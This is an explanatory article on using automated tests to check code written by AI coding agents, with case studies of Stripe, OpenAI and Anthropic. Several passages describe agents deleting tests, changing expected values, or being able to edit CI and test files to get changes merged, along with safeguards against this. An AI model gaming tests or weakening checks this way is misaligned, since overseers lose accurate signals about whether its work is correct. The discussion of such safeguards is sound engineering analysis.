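# Automated tests as the main check on code written by AI agents

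## What automated tests check and how they stand in for reading the code

An AI coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and proposes changes to a program with little or no supervision during the task. Software teams have long had a colleague read a proposed change and a computer run tests on it before it reaches customers. Agents now write code faster than colleagues can read it, so some teams read less of it and use the test results to decide whether to accept a change.

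An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. How much a passing test proves depends on how much of the software it ran and where the expected result came from.

### The pull request and the merge gate

On most teams, a developer or agent edits a separate copy of the main codebase and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes to be checked before they are added to the shared version. The PR's page shows the diff, which is the lines the change adds and removes, and reading the code in this setting mostly means reading the diff.

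Opening the PR starts continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds the software and runs its tests on each proposed change. The term originally referred to a practice that IEEE's *Continuous integration* traces to extreme programming, a software method of the late 1990s. In this practice, developers merge their work into the shared version at least once a day, and every merge triggers a build and a test run that reports within minutes. Earlier teams had worked on separate versions for long stretches and combined them near the end of a release, which took an unpredictable amount of time.

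The merge gate is the set of checks and approvals that a PR must pass before it joins the main codebase. On GitHub, the largest host of shared code, a project's owners can block PRs that fail required checks and can separately require a certain number of approving reviews, as GitHub's *Managing protected branches* explains. A team can therefore require every test and no approvals. GitHub's *About protected branches* adds that a required check satisfies the gate if its status is successful, neutral or skipped, so a PR can merge even if a required test job never ran. This matters more when no person reviews the change.

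### One discount, four kinds of test

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to take 10% off every order of €50 or more. The job touches a pricing service that works out the total, a payment service that charges the card, and the checkout page in the customer's browser. In the pricing service the agent writes this function, with all amounts in cents:

```
def total(cart):
    if cart > 5000:
        return cart * 90 // 100
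    return cart
```

A unit test is a fast test of one function or component in isolation. Here it calls `total` with a number and checks the result. The function uses `>` where it should use `>=`, so a customer whose basket comes to exactly €50.00 pays full price. A unit test that calls `total` with 5000 and expects 4500 gets 5000 back, and fails. The shop's slower tests all use an €80 basket, which gets its discount, so they pass. A slow test could use a €50 basket too, but teams usually leave cases around a boundary to unit tests, which run in milliseconds, so it is practical to have fifty of them.

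An integration test checks that several components, such as a service and its database, work together. Suppose the agent has fixed the comparison, and for the €80 basket the pricing service now sends the payment service the number 7200, meaning cents. The payment service takes amounts in euros, so it charges the customer €7,200. The unit tests for both services still pass. The pricing tests check that the service sends 7200, and the payment tests check that an input of 72 produces a charge of €72. Each set replaces the other service with a mock, a stand-in based on its writer's assumption about the units. An integration test starts both real services, sends the basket through and checks the recorded charge. It fails because the charge is €7,200 instead of €72.

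An end-to-end test runs the whole application and follows a user's path through it, usually with a script that drives a real browser. The shop's script opens the checkout page, checks that the total is €72.00, presses the order button and waits for a thank-you page. It would have missed the €7,200 charge, because the page takes its total from the pricing service and the card company's test mode accepts any amount. It does catch a fault in the page itself, where the agent's code disables the order button while the discounted total loads and never enables it again. Nobody can buy anything, but the unit and integration tests miss the fault because both services work and none of those tests opens the page. The end-to-end test fails because the thank-you page never appears.

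A smoke test is a short check that the software starts and its most basic functions respond. Teams often run one right after deployment, when the new version reaches the machines that customers use. Those machines have different passwords, addresses and settings from the CI machines. If the live pricing service lacks the password to its database, the checkout page will return an error even if every test before the merge passed. The smoke test requests that page, detects the error, and gives the team a reason to roll back, or return the service to its earlier version. It doesn't check whether the discount is correct, so it would pass with any of the other three faults present.

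Some layers can run after the merge. The engineer Benjamin Cane (2026) recommends running unit tests, tests of each service alone and tests of the assembled platform on every PR. He recommends running full customer journeys, performance tests and chaos tests (which break parts of the system on purpose) every night or every few hours, partly because memory leaks and gradual slowdowns take time to appear. If the shop followed that schedule and ran its browser script only at night, it could merge the code with the dead order button in the afternoon and not find the fault until the next morning.

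### The test pyramid

The usual advice, known as the test pyramid, is to write many unit tests, fewer integration tests, and few end-to-end tests. Mike Cohn, a consultant on agile software development, published it in his 2009 book *Succeeding with Agile*. According to Martin Fowler's *Test Pyramid* (2012), Cohn first drew it in 2003 or 2004 in conversation with the tester Lisa Crispin, and Jason Huggins independently arrived at the same idea around 2006.

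The pyramid has few tests at the top because tests that run through the screen are expensive. Cohn's example, in Mountain Goat Software's *The Forgotten Layer of the Test Automation Pyramid*, is a calculator with a multiply button and a divide button. A team could test it entirely through the screen, with scripts that type two numbers, press a button and read the answer. But a dozen multiplication cases would exercise the same button and display code a dozen times, and Cohn calls such tests "brittle, expensive, and time consuming". He would move most of those cases to a middle layer of tests that call the multiply service without going through the screen. He also favors unit tests because a failure points to a particular line or somewhere near it, whereas a report that the program retrieves member records wrongly may leave a programmer with a thousand lines to search.

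Fowler adds that tests run through the screen slow every build, and that one improvement to the interface can break many of them. They are also more likely to be flaky, sometimes passing and sometimes failing on the same code, so people stop trusting them. The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00017 Test pyramid* standard, last updated in October 2025, still requires the ministry's teams to avoid large numbers of end-to-end tests, though it says complex integrations or AI may need more.

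The test pyramid assumes that high-level tests are slower, less reliable and harder to modify than low-level ones, which can change. Fowler says in a footnote that if a team's high-level tests are fast, reliable and easy to modify, it doesn't need the lower ones. Agents make browser scripts easier to write and repair, and the software engineer Addy Osmani, in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), finds current agents surprisingly good at designing end-to-end tests. Running time and flakiness are harder to reduce. Some testers, as in *Flow Focused Testing Strategies* (2025), dispute the whole idea of choosing tests to fit a shape such as the pyramid.

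### Where the expected answer comes from

Every test of the discount needed an expected result to compare with, whether 4500, a charge of €72 or a thank-you page. Whatever tells a test what the correct result is is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a research survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978 and defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false. It is partial because it returns no verdict for many behaviours. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Unsound oracles let faults through, while incomplete ones raise false alarms, as when a test fails because somebody reworded a button.

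Barr and colleagues sort test oracles, the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, by where they come from. A formal specification can define the correct output, though few industrial projects have one. An earlier version of the program can also provide output to compare against. Some failures can be recognized without a specification, such as crashes, which are wrong in almost any program. When none of these oracles is available, a person has to judge the output.

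For the discount, the expected result of 4500 comes from the words "€50 or more" in the request. An agent that misreads them as "more than €50" will write `>` in the code, and if it also writes the test, it will expect 5000 at exactly €50. The test will then pass with the faulty code and fail if someone corrects the code.

Line coverage, a popular measure of test quality, is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, and it does not reveal this problem. Two bare calls, `total(8000)` and `total(4000)`, run every line of the function above and give it 100% coverage. Neither call compares its result with anything, so the function could return zero for every basket and the tests would still pass. Adding the expected values, 7200 and 4000, would catch that error, but coverage stays at 100% and the fault at exactly €50 still goes unnoticed because no test tries 5000. Osmani describes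 developers who require coverage above 70% before merging. Such a threshold finds code that no test has run. Mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a test suite detects, comes closer to measuring whether the tests check anything.

### The arithmetic of layers

Teams that rely on tests usually argue that each layer catches what the previous one missed. Take 100 faults. If the unit tests miss 30% of them, 30 go on to the integration tests; if those miss 50%, 15 go on; if the end-to-end tests miss 60% of the 15, 9 escape. As a product:

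0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if each rate describes the faults that reach that layer. If end-to-end tests miss 60% of a fair sample of all faults, that rate is probably too low for the 15 faults that have slipped past two layers, because those are probably harder to catch than average.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how much this matters. Let a(i) be the probability that method A misses fault i, and b(i) the same for method B. For one particular fault the two methods may well fail independently, so the chance that both miss it is a(i) × b(i). Averaged over all faults, weighted by how common each one is, that becomes:

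P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and the product of their miss rates then underestimates the share of faults that both miss. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of an easy half of all faults and 90% of a hard half, so each misses 50% overall. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 25%, but both layers miss 1% of the easy faults and 81% of the hard ones, which is 41% of all faults.

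At the extreme, every fault that gets past the best layer also gets past the others. In the example of three layers, 30 faults in 100 would then escape, as many as with unit tests alone. Covariance can also be negative, when one method is strong where the other is weak, and the combination then catches more faults than independence predicts. The discount faults were of this kind, since only one layer could detect each fault. Littlewood and colleagues also proved that applying the same method twice never does better than independence predicts, and does worse unless all faults are equally hard to find. A second thousand unit tests in the same style as the first thousand will catch fewer new faults.

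A person reading the diff adds another layer of checking. If a reader misses 60% of the faults that the tests let through, the 9 escaping faults fall to about 5. Readers also look for different things from tests, such as a security hole or a second copy of existing code, so they may be less likely to miss the same faults. Dropping the reader does the most harm where that is true. Escaped faults also differ in how much they matter. Littlewood and colleagues treat finding faults and making a program reliable as separate measures because a method may be good at finding faults that hardly ever cause a failure.

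### Why teams read less

GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, written for the code-hosting company's own engineers, describes a project in which four people produced 135,000 lines of code in two weeks, with agents generating 95% of it. If the four had divided the code evenly and read all of it once in those two weeks, each would have read about 3,400 lines every working day.

The best measurements of the growing load on human reviewers come from one software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged PRs per engineer within a year, and the company came close in the tenth month. By the end of the study, AI tools were writing about 90% of the PRs. The number of PRs had grown 3.1-fold since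 early 2025 while the pool of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of PRs that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review bots, which read a diff and comment on it, rose from 19% to 84%.

Reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change, did not become more common as a share of PRs. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but claim nothing more, because many defects and outages never lead to a revert. They also did not measure what the company's tests caught. Their figures show that people read less of the code as its volume grew, at a company that set no spending limits on AI tools and where conditions favoured the change.

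Other firms show a similar pattern. Faros, which sells engineering analytics, reports in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* that across 22,000 developers, median review time rose fivefold and 31% more pull requests merged without any review. AI-written code may also take more discussion per change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code.

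Open-source projects have moved the other way on one measure. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent-written PRs in their GitHub sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written PRs. But for 40.1% of agent-written PRs, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues show that the comparison with human-written PRs reverses depending on whether that developer is counted as an independent reviewer or as the author.

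They also collected practitioners' writing about the pressure. Some describe reviewers who now skim code instead of reading it, and who approve it faster because it looks polished. Review under that load is less reliable than was assumed in the calculation above.

### How professionals supervised agents in 2025

In the second half of 2025, experienced developers still normally read the code that agents wrote for them. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) at UC San Diego and Cornell watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed 99 more, all between August and October. Every participant had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI and stop looking at the code.

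Nine of the 13, all working in fields they knew, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions, refused some of the software it tried to install, and tried out the result on the screen. The thirteenth wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. Because their tasks were unfamiliar, the three who relied on testing were the least able to judge the code by reading it, which suggests that they tested because they had little choice.

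Developers also tested in the other sessions. Five of the 13 tested more systematically with agents than without, and one had the agent write tests for every change. But they still tested screens, databases and remote applications by hand, and integration and end-to-end tests would have to replace those manual checks. They also kept the work small, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, even when the written plan had 70 steps.

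In the survey, 19 respondents called agents suitable for writing tests and 2 called them unsuitable. Only 5 called them suitable for producing code that needs no changes or verification, while 23 called them unsuitable. Nobody thought agents were fit to work with complete autonomy. Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents from AI-related projects on GitHub, so most were well disposed to the tools, which makes their caution more telling. However, the study is small, and its 13 sessions were single sittings with 2025 models. The researchers note that the tools have since improved and that the need for line-by-line review may have shrunk.

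### Four questions to ask of a team

A passing test result means different things on different teams, depending on who controls the tests. Four questions show these differences, and GitLab's playbook gives one set of answers.

GitLab tells its engineers never to give an agent a task without a failing test, which then defines when the task is done. A test written before the code cannot be based on the code's mistakes. For old code that an agent is about to reorganise, GitLab's playbook has the agent write tests that record what the program does today, and a person reviews them. Those tests will also preserve old bugs.

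An agent facing a failing test can fix the code or change the test. GitLab lists deleting tests as a known failure of agents and recommends a CI job that blocks the merge when the number of tests falls, unless the PR has a special label. Counting tests would not detect an agent that kept the test but changed its expected value from 4500 to 5000.

In GitLab's scheme, the agent reads the test results first, in a report that shows only the failures. According to the playbook, people should stay out of this loop because they are its slowest part, and should keep their time for design and review. A person examines the change after the automated checks have passed.

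When a test fails, GitLab sends the failure back to the agent, which tries again. Other teams may call a person or rerun the test in case it was flaky, and after deployment they may roll back the change. Fowler's *Test Pyramid* recommends that when a high-level test exposes a bug, developers write a unit test that reproduces it before fixing the code. This advice predates agents but applies to them. A team that followed it would have a fast test for each fault its slow tests had found, and the agent's next attempt would be checked against the new test.

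## Stripe: agents working against an existing suite of three million tests

At the payments company Stripe, most of the tests that check an agent's work existed before the agent did. *Minions*, a two-part account by Stripe engineer Alistair Gray published in February 2026, describes the company's in-house AI coding agents, called minions. An engineer gives a minion a task, and it works unattended until it has a change ready for review. The first part reported over 1,000 merged pull requests a week from minions, and the second, ten days later, reported over 1,300. People reviewed all the code in these pull requests, which was written entirely by minions.

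Stripe's code is hard for an agent to work on. It runs to hundreds of millions of lines and uses many in-house libraries that are unfamiliar to language models. It also moves well over $1 trillion a year, under obligations to banks and regulators. An agent has to change this code without breaking anything, and Stripe checks for breakage with more than three million automated tests.

### From a Slack message to a pull request

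A run usually starts in Slack, a workplace chat service. An engineer tags the minion app in a discussion, and the agent receives the whole thread and any links in it. An emoji reaction also works, according to *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* by Vo (2026), who interviewed the Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski. Kaliski's prompt is "Implement this task completely", followed by the Slack message. In Stripe's *Developer keynote* in April 2026, Michelle Bu, who leads developer experience, asked a minion from the stage to remove an outdated "public preview" label from a documentation page. The change was ready for review before the keynote ended.

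Each minion gets its own devbox, a cloud machine with Stripe's code and services already on it, so minions can't overwrite each other's files. A devbox is ready in about ten seconds because Stripe keeps a pool of them prepared in advance. Engineers also use devboxes for their own work and may have half a dozen running at once.

On the devbox, the minion follows what Stripe calls a blueprint, a program that sets the order of the steps. The language model decides what to do at steps such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures". Ordinary code handles steps such as "Run configured linters" and "Push changes", so the agent can't skip the linters, which check code for style and simple mistakes without running it.

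The push uploads the minion's code, and CI runs the tests relevant to the change. Some tests come with an automatic fix, which CI applies without involving the model. If a test fails and has no automatic fix, the blueprint sends the failure back to the minion, which gets one attempt to fix it on the devbox. The minion pushes again and CI runs a second time. After that, Stripe returns the branch to the engineer who started the run.

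That engineer reads the result. If the code looks good, the engineer opens the PR and asks a colleague to review it. If not, the engineer can give the minion more instructions or finish the job by hand. Two people therefore look at each change before it merges. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the developer who had set the agent to work was often the only person to look at a change before it merged.

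### How CI chooses the tests

Stripe, whose backend is mostly written in the programming language Ruby, said in April 2026 that running its Ruby tests one after another would take four months. The company spreads the tests over many machines and skips most of them. An average build runs about 5% of the Ruby suite, and at least half of all builds run less than 0.5%. For a typical change, Stripe therefore runs a few hundred of its roughly 100,000 test files.

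To choose them, Stripe needs to know which tests depend on which files. It records every file that each test opens, because a Ruby program can decide what code to load while it runs, which makes reading the code unreliable. If a minion edits the file that rounds currency amounts, CI looks up the test files that opened it in an earlier build and runs those. The record also covers settings and templates, which an analysis of the Ruby code could miss. If the system loads the changed file before every test, CI runs the whole suite.

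The dangerous error in selecting tests is skipping one that would have failed. For example, a test that checks every file in a folder also depends on files that haven't been added yet, so no record can link those files to the test. Stripe always runs tests of this kind, and it reruns any test that failed before. Stripe says the selection doesn't sacrifice safety, but it doesn't report how many faults got through because CI skipped a test.

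Stripe's own counts of its tests differ. The account of test selection gives 1.2 million individual tests in Ruby, while the posts on minions give over three million without naming a language. Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory*, a profile by a software vendor, points out that Stripe has not reconciled the two figures. Tests in other languages may explain the gap.

### What an old suite can judge

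The expected results in Stripe's older tests do not depend on how a minion understood its task, so these tests can expose a misreading that the minion's own tests would share, like the one in the shop discount. This protection is strongest when a change should not alter the software's behaviour. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* reports that minions do best on well-defined tasks such as configuration changes, upgrades of outside libraries and minor refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). After a refactoring, every old test should still pass, so a failure is good evidence of a mistake. The old tests do not cover new behaviour. InfoQ says that minions also write tests, and these may be the only ones that check a new feature.

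Minions can probably change old tests too. When Stripe's CI finds a flaky test, it opens a ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix the test, which often means editing it. Stripe also says that after a failed CI run it prompts the minion "to fix failing tests". That wording doesn't rule out changing what a test expects, and Stripe's posts mention no safeguard like GitLab's check on the number of tests. The two engineers would have to notice a weakened test in the diff.

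The tests also make the engineers' code review more useful. Vo argues that without strong CI and good test coverage, a reviewer would have little reason to trust a plausible diff in such a large codebase. Nobody can keep hundreds of millions of lines in mind, so a reviewer can't tell by reading an edit whether it breaks something in a distant part of the code. The suite catches some of these breakages, which leaves the reviewer more time to consider whether the change fulfills the request made in Slack and whether it belongs in the code.

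### Why a run gets only two rounds of CI

Stripe says it set the limit because each round takes time and money, and because a model gains less from each further round against the full CI suite. If all 1,300 merged PRs used both rounds, they would account for 2,600 builds a week, about 5% of the 50,000 that Stripe runs. With ten rounds each, they would account for 13,000. Port interprets the limit as a response to strain on the CI system more than a judgement on the quality of the agents' work, and these numbers make that plausible.

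The limit has a further benefit that Stripe doesn't mention. Suppose a minion can't solve a task, but each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a wrong change that happens to pass the tests. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one wrong change gets through is:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% after two attempts

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% after twenty attempts

The 5% figure is invented, and real attempts are not independent, since the agent learns from each failure. But a long series of retries still selects for changes that pass, whether or not they are right. An engineer who gets the branch back after two failures at least knows that the agent had trouble with the task.

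A minion gets only two CI rounds, so Stripe runs quick checks before the push to avoid losing a round to a trivial error. Stripe calls this "shifting feedback left", meaning towards the start of the process. A program on the devbox picks the lint rules that apply to the change and runs them in under five seconds. The blueprint repeats this step until the code is clean, and only then pushes. The full test suite is too large for one devbox, so it runs in CI. Flaky tests remain a problem because a false alarm can use up one of the two rounds.

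### What the isolation protects

An agent on an engineer's laptop can reach anything the engineer's passwords give access to, so many coding tools ask before they run a risky command. A minion works with nobody there to ask, so Stripe lets it run any command on its devbox without confirmation and relies on the devbox to contain any damage.

The devboxes run in Stripe's testing (QA) environment. From there, a minion can't reach real user data, the production services that customers use, or arbitrary internet addresses. If it deletes the wrong folder, it ruins one machine, which the engineer can replace in seconds. Minions can use tools to reach some systems beyond the devbox, such as internal documentation and tickets. Stripe has nearly 500 of these tools for its agents but gives minions a small selection by default, and separate security controls block destructive actions.

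This isolation protects Stripe only while the agent is working. A fault in the code itself leaves the devbox when the code is pushed, and it reaches customers if the tests and both engineers miss it. The isolation also hides some faults, because code that has never run with real data or live settings may fail on them later. Vo lists two other safeguards for that stage. Stripe runs "end-to-end synthetics", which are scripted imitations of what a customer does, and uses blue-green deployment, which keeps the old version available beside the new one so that a team can switch back quickly.

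Stripe built the devboxes years before agents used them, for engineers who also needed clean, separate machines. Ona's *What we learned at the Background Agents summit* quotes Gray calling them "a strategy credit", an old investment that turned out to be useful for something new. The test suite is the same kind of investment, but it is harder to copy. A new company can rent isolated cloud machines straight away, but its tests have to record how its own software should behave, which people must decide one case at a time, often after something has gone wrong. If agents write the missing tests quickly, the expected results come from the agents rather than from people's decisions.

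### What the published figures show

Stripe's later figures add little to February's figure of 1,300 PRs a week. In April, Stripe said "over 1,000" a week. Background Agents' *Stripe Minions* (2026), a summary of Gray's talk in May, says only "thousands". Minions account for a small part of Stripe's AI-assisted work. Its engineers created over 57,000 PRs with AI help in March, 140% more than three months before. At 1,300 a week, minions would merge about 5,800 in a month, roughly a tenth as many.

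The weekly count doesn't show how often minions succeed, because Stripe doesn't say how many runs it starts. If 1,300 merged PRs a week came from 1,500 runs, the agents would be very reliable, but if they came from 6,000, engineers would be discarding or rewriting most of the output. The count covers only PRs with no human-written code, so it leaves out runs that an engineer finished by hand. It also counts a one-line documentation change the same as a change to how Stripe charges cards.

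Neither of the two posts on minions reports how many of the minions' changes fail CI, are rejected in review, or are later reverted. The closest thing to a quality figure covers code from every author at the company. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, chief executive Patrick Collison said that critical services were available 99.9996% of the time in 2025, which is about two minutes of downtime, while the company merged well over a thousand PRs a day. But that figure is for the year before Stripe published its minion counts. It also measures only whether the services respond, so a service that charged the wrong amount would still count as available.

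Some faulty AI-written code gets through at Stripe, according to Will Maier, who leads growth engineering there. In StaffEng's 2026 podcast *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November*, he says that some colleagues may feel "deluged by sloppy PRs" and have to clean up bugs that have landed. He is talking about AI tools in general and doesn't say how often this happens. One of his engineers built a whole PR on a hallucinated fact about another team's system. Unit tests that mock the other system can easily miss such a mistake.

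Maier also says that Stripe's new bottlenecks include reviewing and verifying what the tools produce, and Kaliski expects review to become the scarce resource. Minions' 1,300 merged PRs a week already require at least 2,600 readings, because the engineer who started the run and a colleague both read each one. The summary of Gray's talk mentions reviewing agents' PRs according to their risk and who owns the code, which could direct reviewers to the changes that most need attention. It also lists plans for future minions to check their work in a browser, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already do.

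## OpenAI and Anthropic: agents that run the whole application to check their work

A team at OpenAI started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that nobody would write code by hand, so its agents had no long-established test suite to rely on, as Stripe's did. The OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo explains in *Harness engineering* (2026) that the team gave each agent a running copy of the whole application, so that the agent could use the software as a customer would and see whether its change worked.

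The agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote the product code, tests, CI configuration, documentation and scripts that manage the repository. After five months there were about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team began with three engineers directing the work and later grew to seven. Lopopolo puts the average at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI sells Codex. The product is an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and a few testers outside.

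People may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, answers their comments, and repeats this until they all approve it. By April 2026 human review before merging had apparently stopped. The subtitle of Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview with Lopopolo, includes "0% human code, 0% human review". The rate in the title of a later interview, Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), works out to about 1,500 pull requests in five months, if it refers to the whole team.

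### A running copy for every change

As Codex produced more code, the team's bottleneck became the time people had to try it out by hand. OpenAI responded with full-stack test environments. Each one is an isolated, running copy of the whole application for a single change, which an agent can start, operate and discard.

Git, the tool that stores the code's history, can keep several working copies of a project, called worktrees. The team set up the application to start from any worktree, so each agent can run its own copy of the application while working on a change. One agent's half-finished edit then can't break the page that another agent is testing.

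Codex operates its copy of the application through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets a program control the Chrome browser. It can open pages, click, take screenshots and read the DOM, the browser's internal list of everything on the page. If an order button looks grey in a screenshot, Codex can check the DOM to see whether the page has marked it as disabled. Codex records the state of the page, follows a user's path through it, records the state again and compares the two. If something is wrong, it edits the code, restarts the application and repeats the path.

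Each copy also produces its own logs, metrics and traces. Logs record events, metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use, and a trace follows one request through the system and times each step, or span. Codex can search all three while it works, and the environment deletes them when the task ends. An engineer can therefore set performance requirements that clicking through the application would not check. For example, a browser script with a ten-second time limit would pass a checkout that took nine seconds. Lopopolo's examples of such requirements are that a service starts in under 800 milliseconds and that no span in four important user journeys takes longer than two seconds.

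Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. Without the environment, an agent working alone for that long could only run its tests and reread its code.

Like Stripe's devboxes, a private copy of the application can hide faults that appear only with live data or settings. It also needs a stand-in for any outside service the application uses, such as a card company. StrongDM's team builds copies of such services.

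### One bug, from report to merge

By February 2026, Codex could fix a bug and merge the fix from a single prompt. Lopopolo lists the steps in general terms, and the online shop's broken order button from the first section can illustrate them.

Codex first checks that the current code works, so it won't mistake an older failure for this one. It starts the application, puts €80 of goods in a basket, opens the checkout page, finds the button disabled and records a video of the failure. The trace shows that the pricing service responded promptly, which suggests the fault is in the page itself. Codex finds the code that disables the button and adds the missing line that enables it again. It then restarts the application, repeats the same clicks, reaches the thank-you page and records a second video.

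Codex then opens the pull request. A reviewing agent might ask what happens if the pricing service returns an error, and Codex would change the code or reply. If the build fails, Codex fixes it. It asks a person only when a decision needs judgement, such as whether the shop should take an order at full price if it can't calculate the discount. Otherwise, Codex merges the change itself.

The second video is evidence of a fix because Codex reproduced the bug first. The same clicks failed before the edit and succeeded after it, so the edit probably fixed the bug. If Codex had only tried the page afterwards, a success might mean that its clicks had never triggered the bug. A person can also check the two videos more quickly than a diff.

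However, the video doesn't show whether the button will still work after later changes. Codex deletes the environment, so the check won't be repeated unless Codex also writes a test that CI will run on those changes. Fowler recommends such a test for every bug found through high-level testing. Lopopolo says that Codex writes the project's tests, but doesn't say whether it adds one for each fix.

In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a broader criticism. She observes that the measures OpenAI describes mostly keep the code orderly, and she finds no account of how the team verifies that the software does what it should. Much of Lopopolo's account does concern order. For example, code in each business area may depend on other code in only one direction, through a fixed series of layers from data types up to the screen. Linters written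 by Codex reject any violation, with an error message that explains how to fix it. Code that follows all these rules can still behave incorrectly, for example by calculating the wrong price.

The browser checks and the engineers' remaining work partly address this criticism. The engineers turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria, which define what a finished change must do, and they validate the outcomes, so the expected results come at least partly from people. But Lopopolo gives no figures for faults, failed changes or rollbacks that would show how well this works. Codex also writes both the tests and the CI configuration, and Lopopolo mentions no rule against an agent weakening either one to get its change merged. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

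### The Claude Code team

An agent also writes most of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of its code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). Addy Osmani, whose earlier advice on testing appears in the first section, now writes for Anthropic. The company's *Running an AI-native engineering org* lists verification, code review and security as the team's new bottlenecks.

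The Claude Code team puts each change through more checks than OpenAI's team does. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes them in order. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's work reviews the diff. CI then runs tests on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs in parallel while others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate pass looks for security holes, and an unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge. A classifier rates the change's risk and sets the number of human approvals required, from zero to two.

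Each approved change enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks with the change applied to the latest version of the code. This catches changes that pass on their own but break something together. After the merge, the new feature stays behind a flag that can turn it off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the feature before customers do.

An agent could bypass all of these checks if it could edit them, so some parts of the code always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These parts include billing, the automatic updater and the CI files, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's critique of the process. The `/ship` command, which tells Claude to look after a pull request for up to seven days and work on any checks that fail, has a similar restriction. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani,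 2026) says that the command won't commit changes to files that set rules, including everything in the folder where GitHub keeps CI configuration. Anthropic also advises customers to save a failing test first and then block the agent from editing test files while it works on the fix.

The team also tests its AI reviewer by turning every past incident into a test case. It keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the change raises the reviewer's score on those cases. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and sends the change back to the author to rethink, much as Stripe hands a branch back to an engineer after two rounds of CI.

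From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the team had previously reverted 20 of 1,000 PRs, doubling the PRs and cutting the share by 40% would give 24 reverts out of 2,000. Each change therefore became safer by this measure, but the total number of reverts changed little. The measure also misses faults that the team corrects with a new change or by switching off the flag. Wang says the team invested heavily in making mistakes quick to undo, so some of the fall may reflect a change in how the team deals with faults. Anthropic also sells the review agents that it credits for the improvement.

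paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so the reviewers may all miss the same things. This is the covariance that Littlewood and colleagues described. In one of paddo's benchmarks, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while a Gemini model from Google passed them every time. In five weeks of paddo's own work, another company's model reviewed a change after Claude on 51 occasions. In 45 of them it found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund counted twice.

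These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. Twelve of the 29 serious cases came from one pull request, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. There was also no control, so paddo's counts don't show how many of the same bugs a second review by Claude might have found.

A March 2026 bug in Claude Code got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn too, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took over a week to trace the cause, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions.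 An end-to-end test would have caught the bug only if it had left a session idle for an hour, or simulated the hour, and then continued for several turns.

### The dispute over the pyramid

Osmani nevertheless recommends end-to-end tests, the smallest layer of the test pyramid, for teams that can concentrate on only one kind of test. He also recommends property tests, which check a general rule against thousands of generated inputs, and differential tests, which compare an old system with its replacement.

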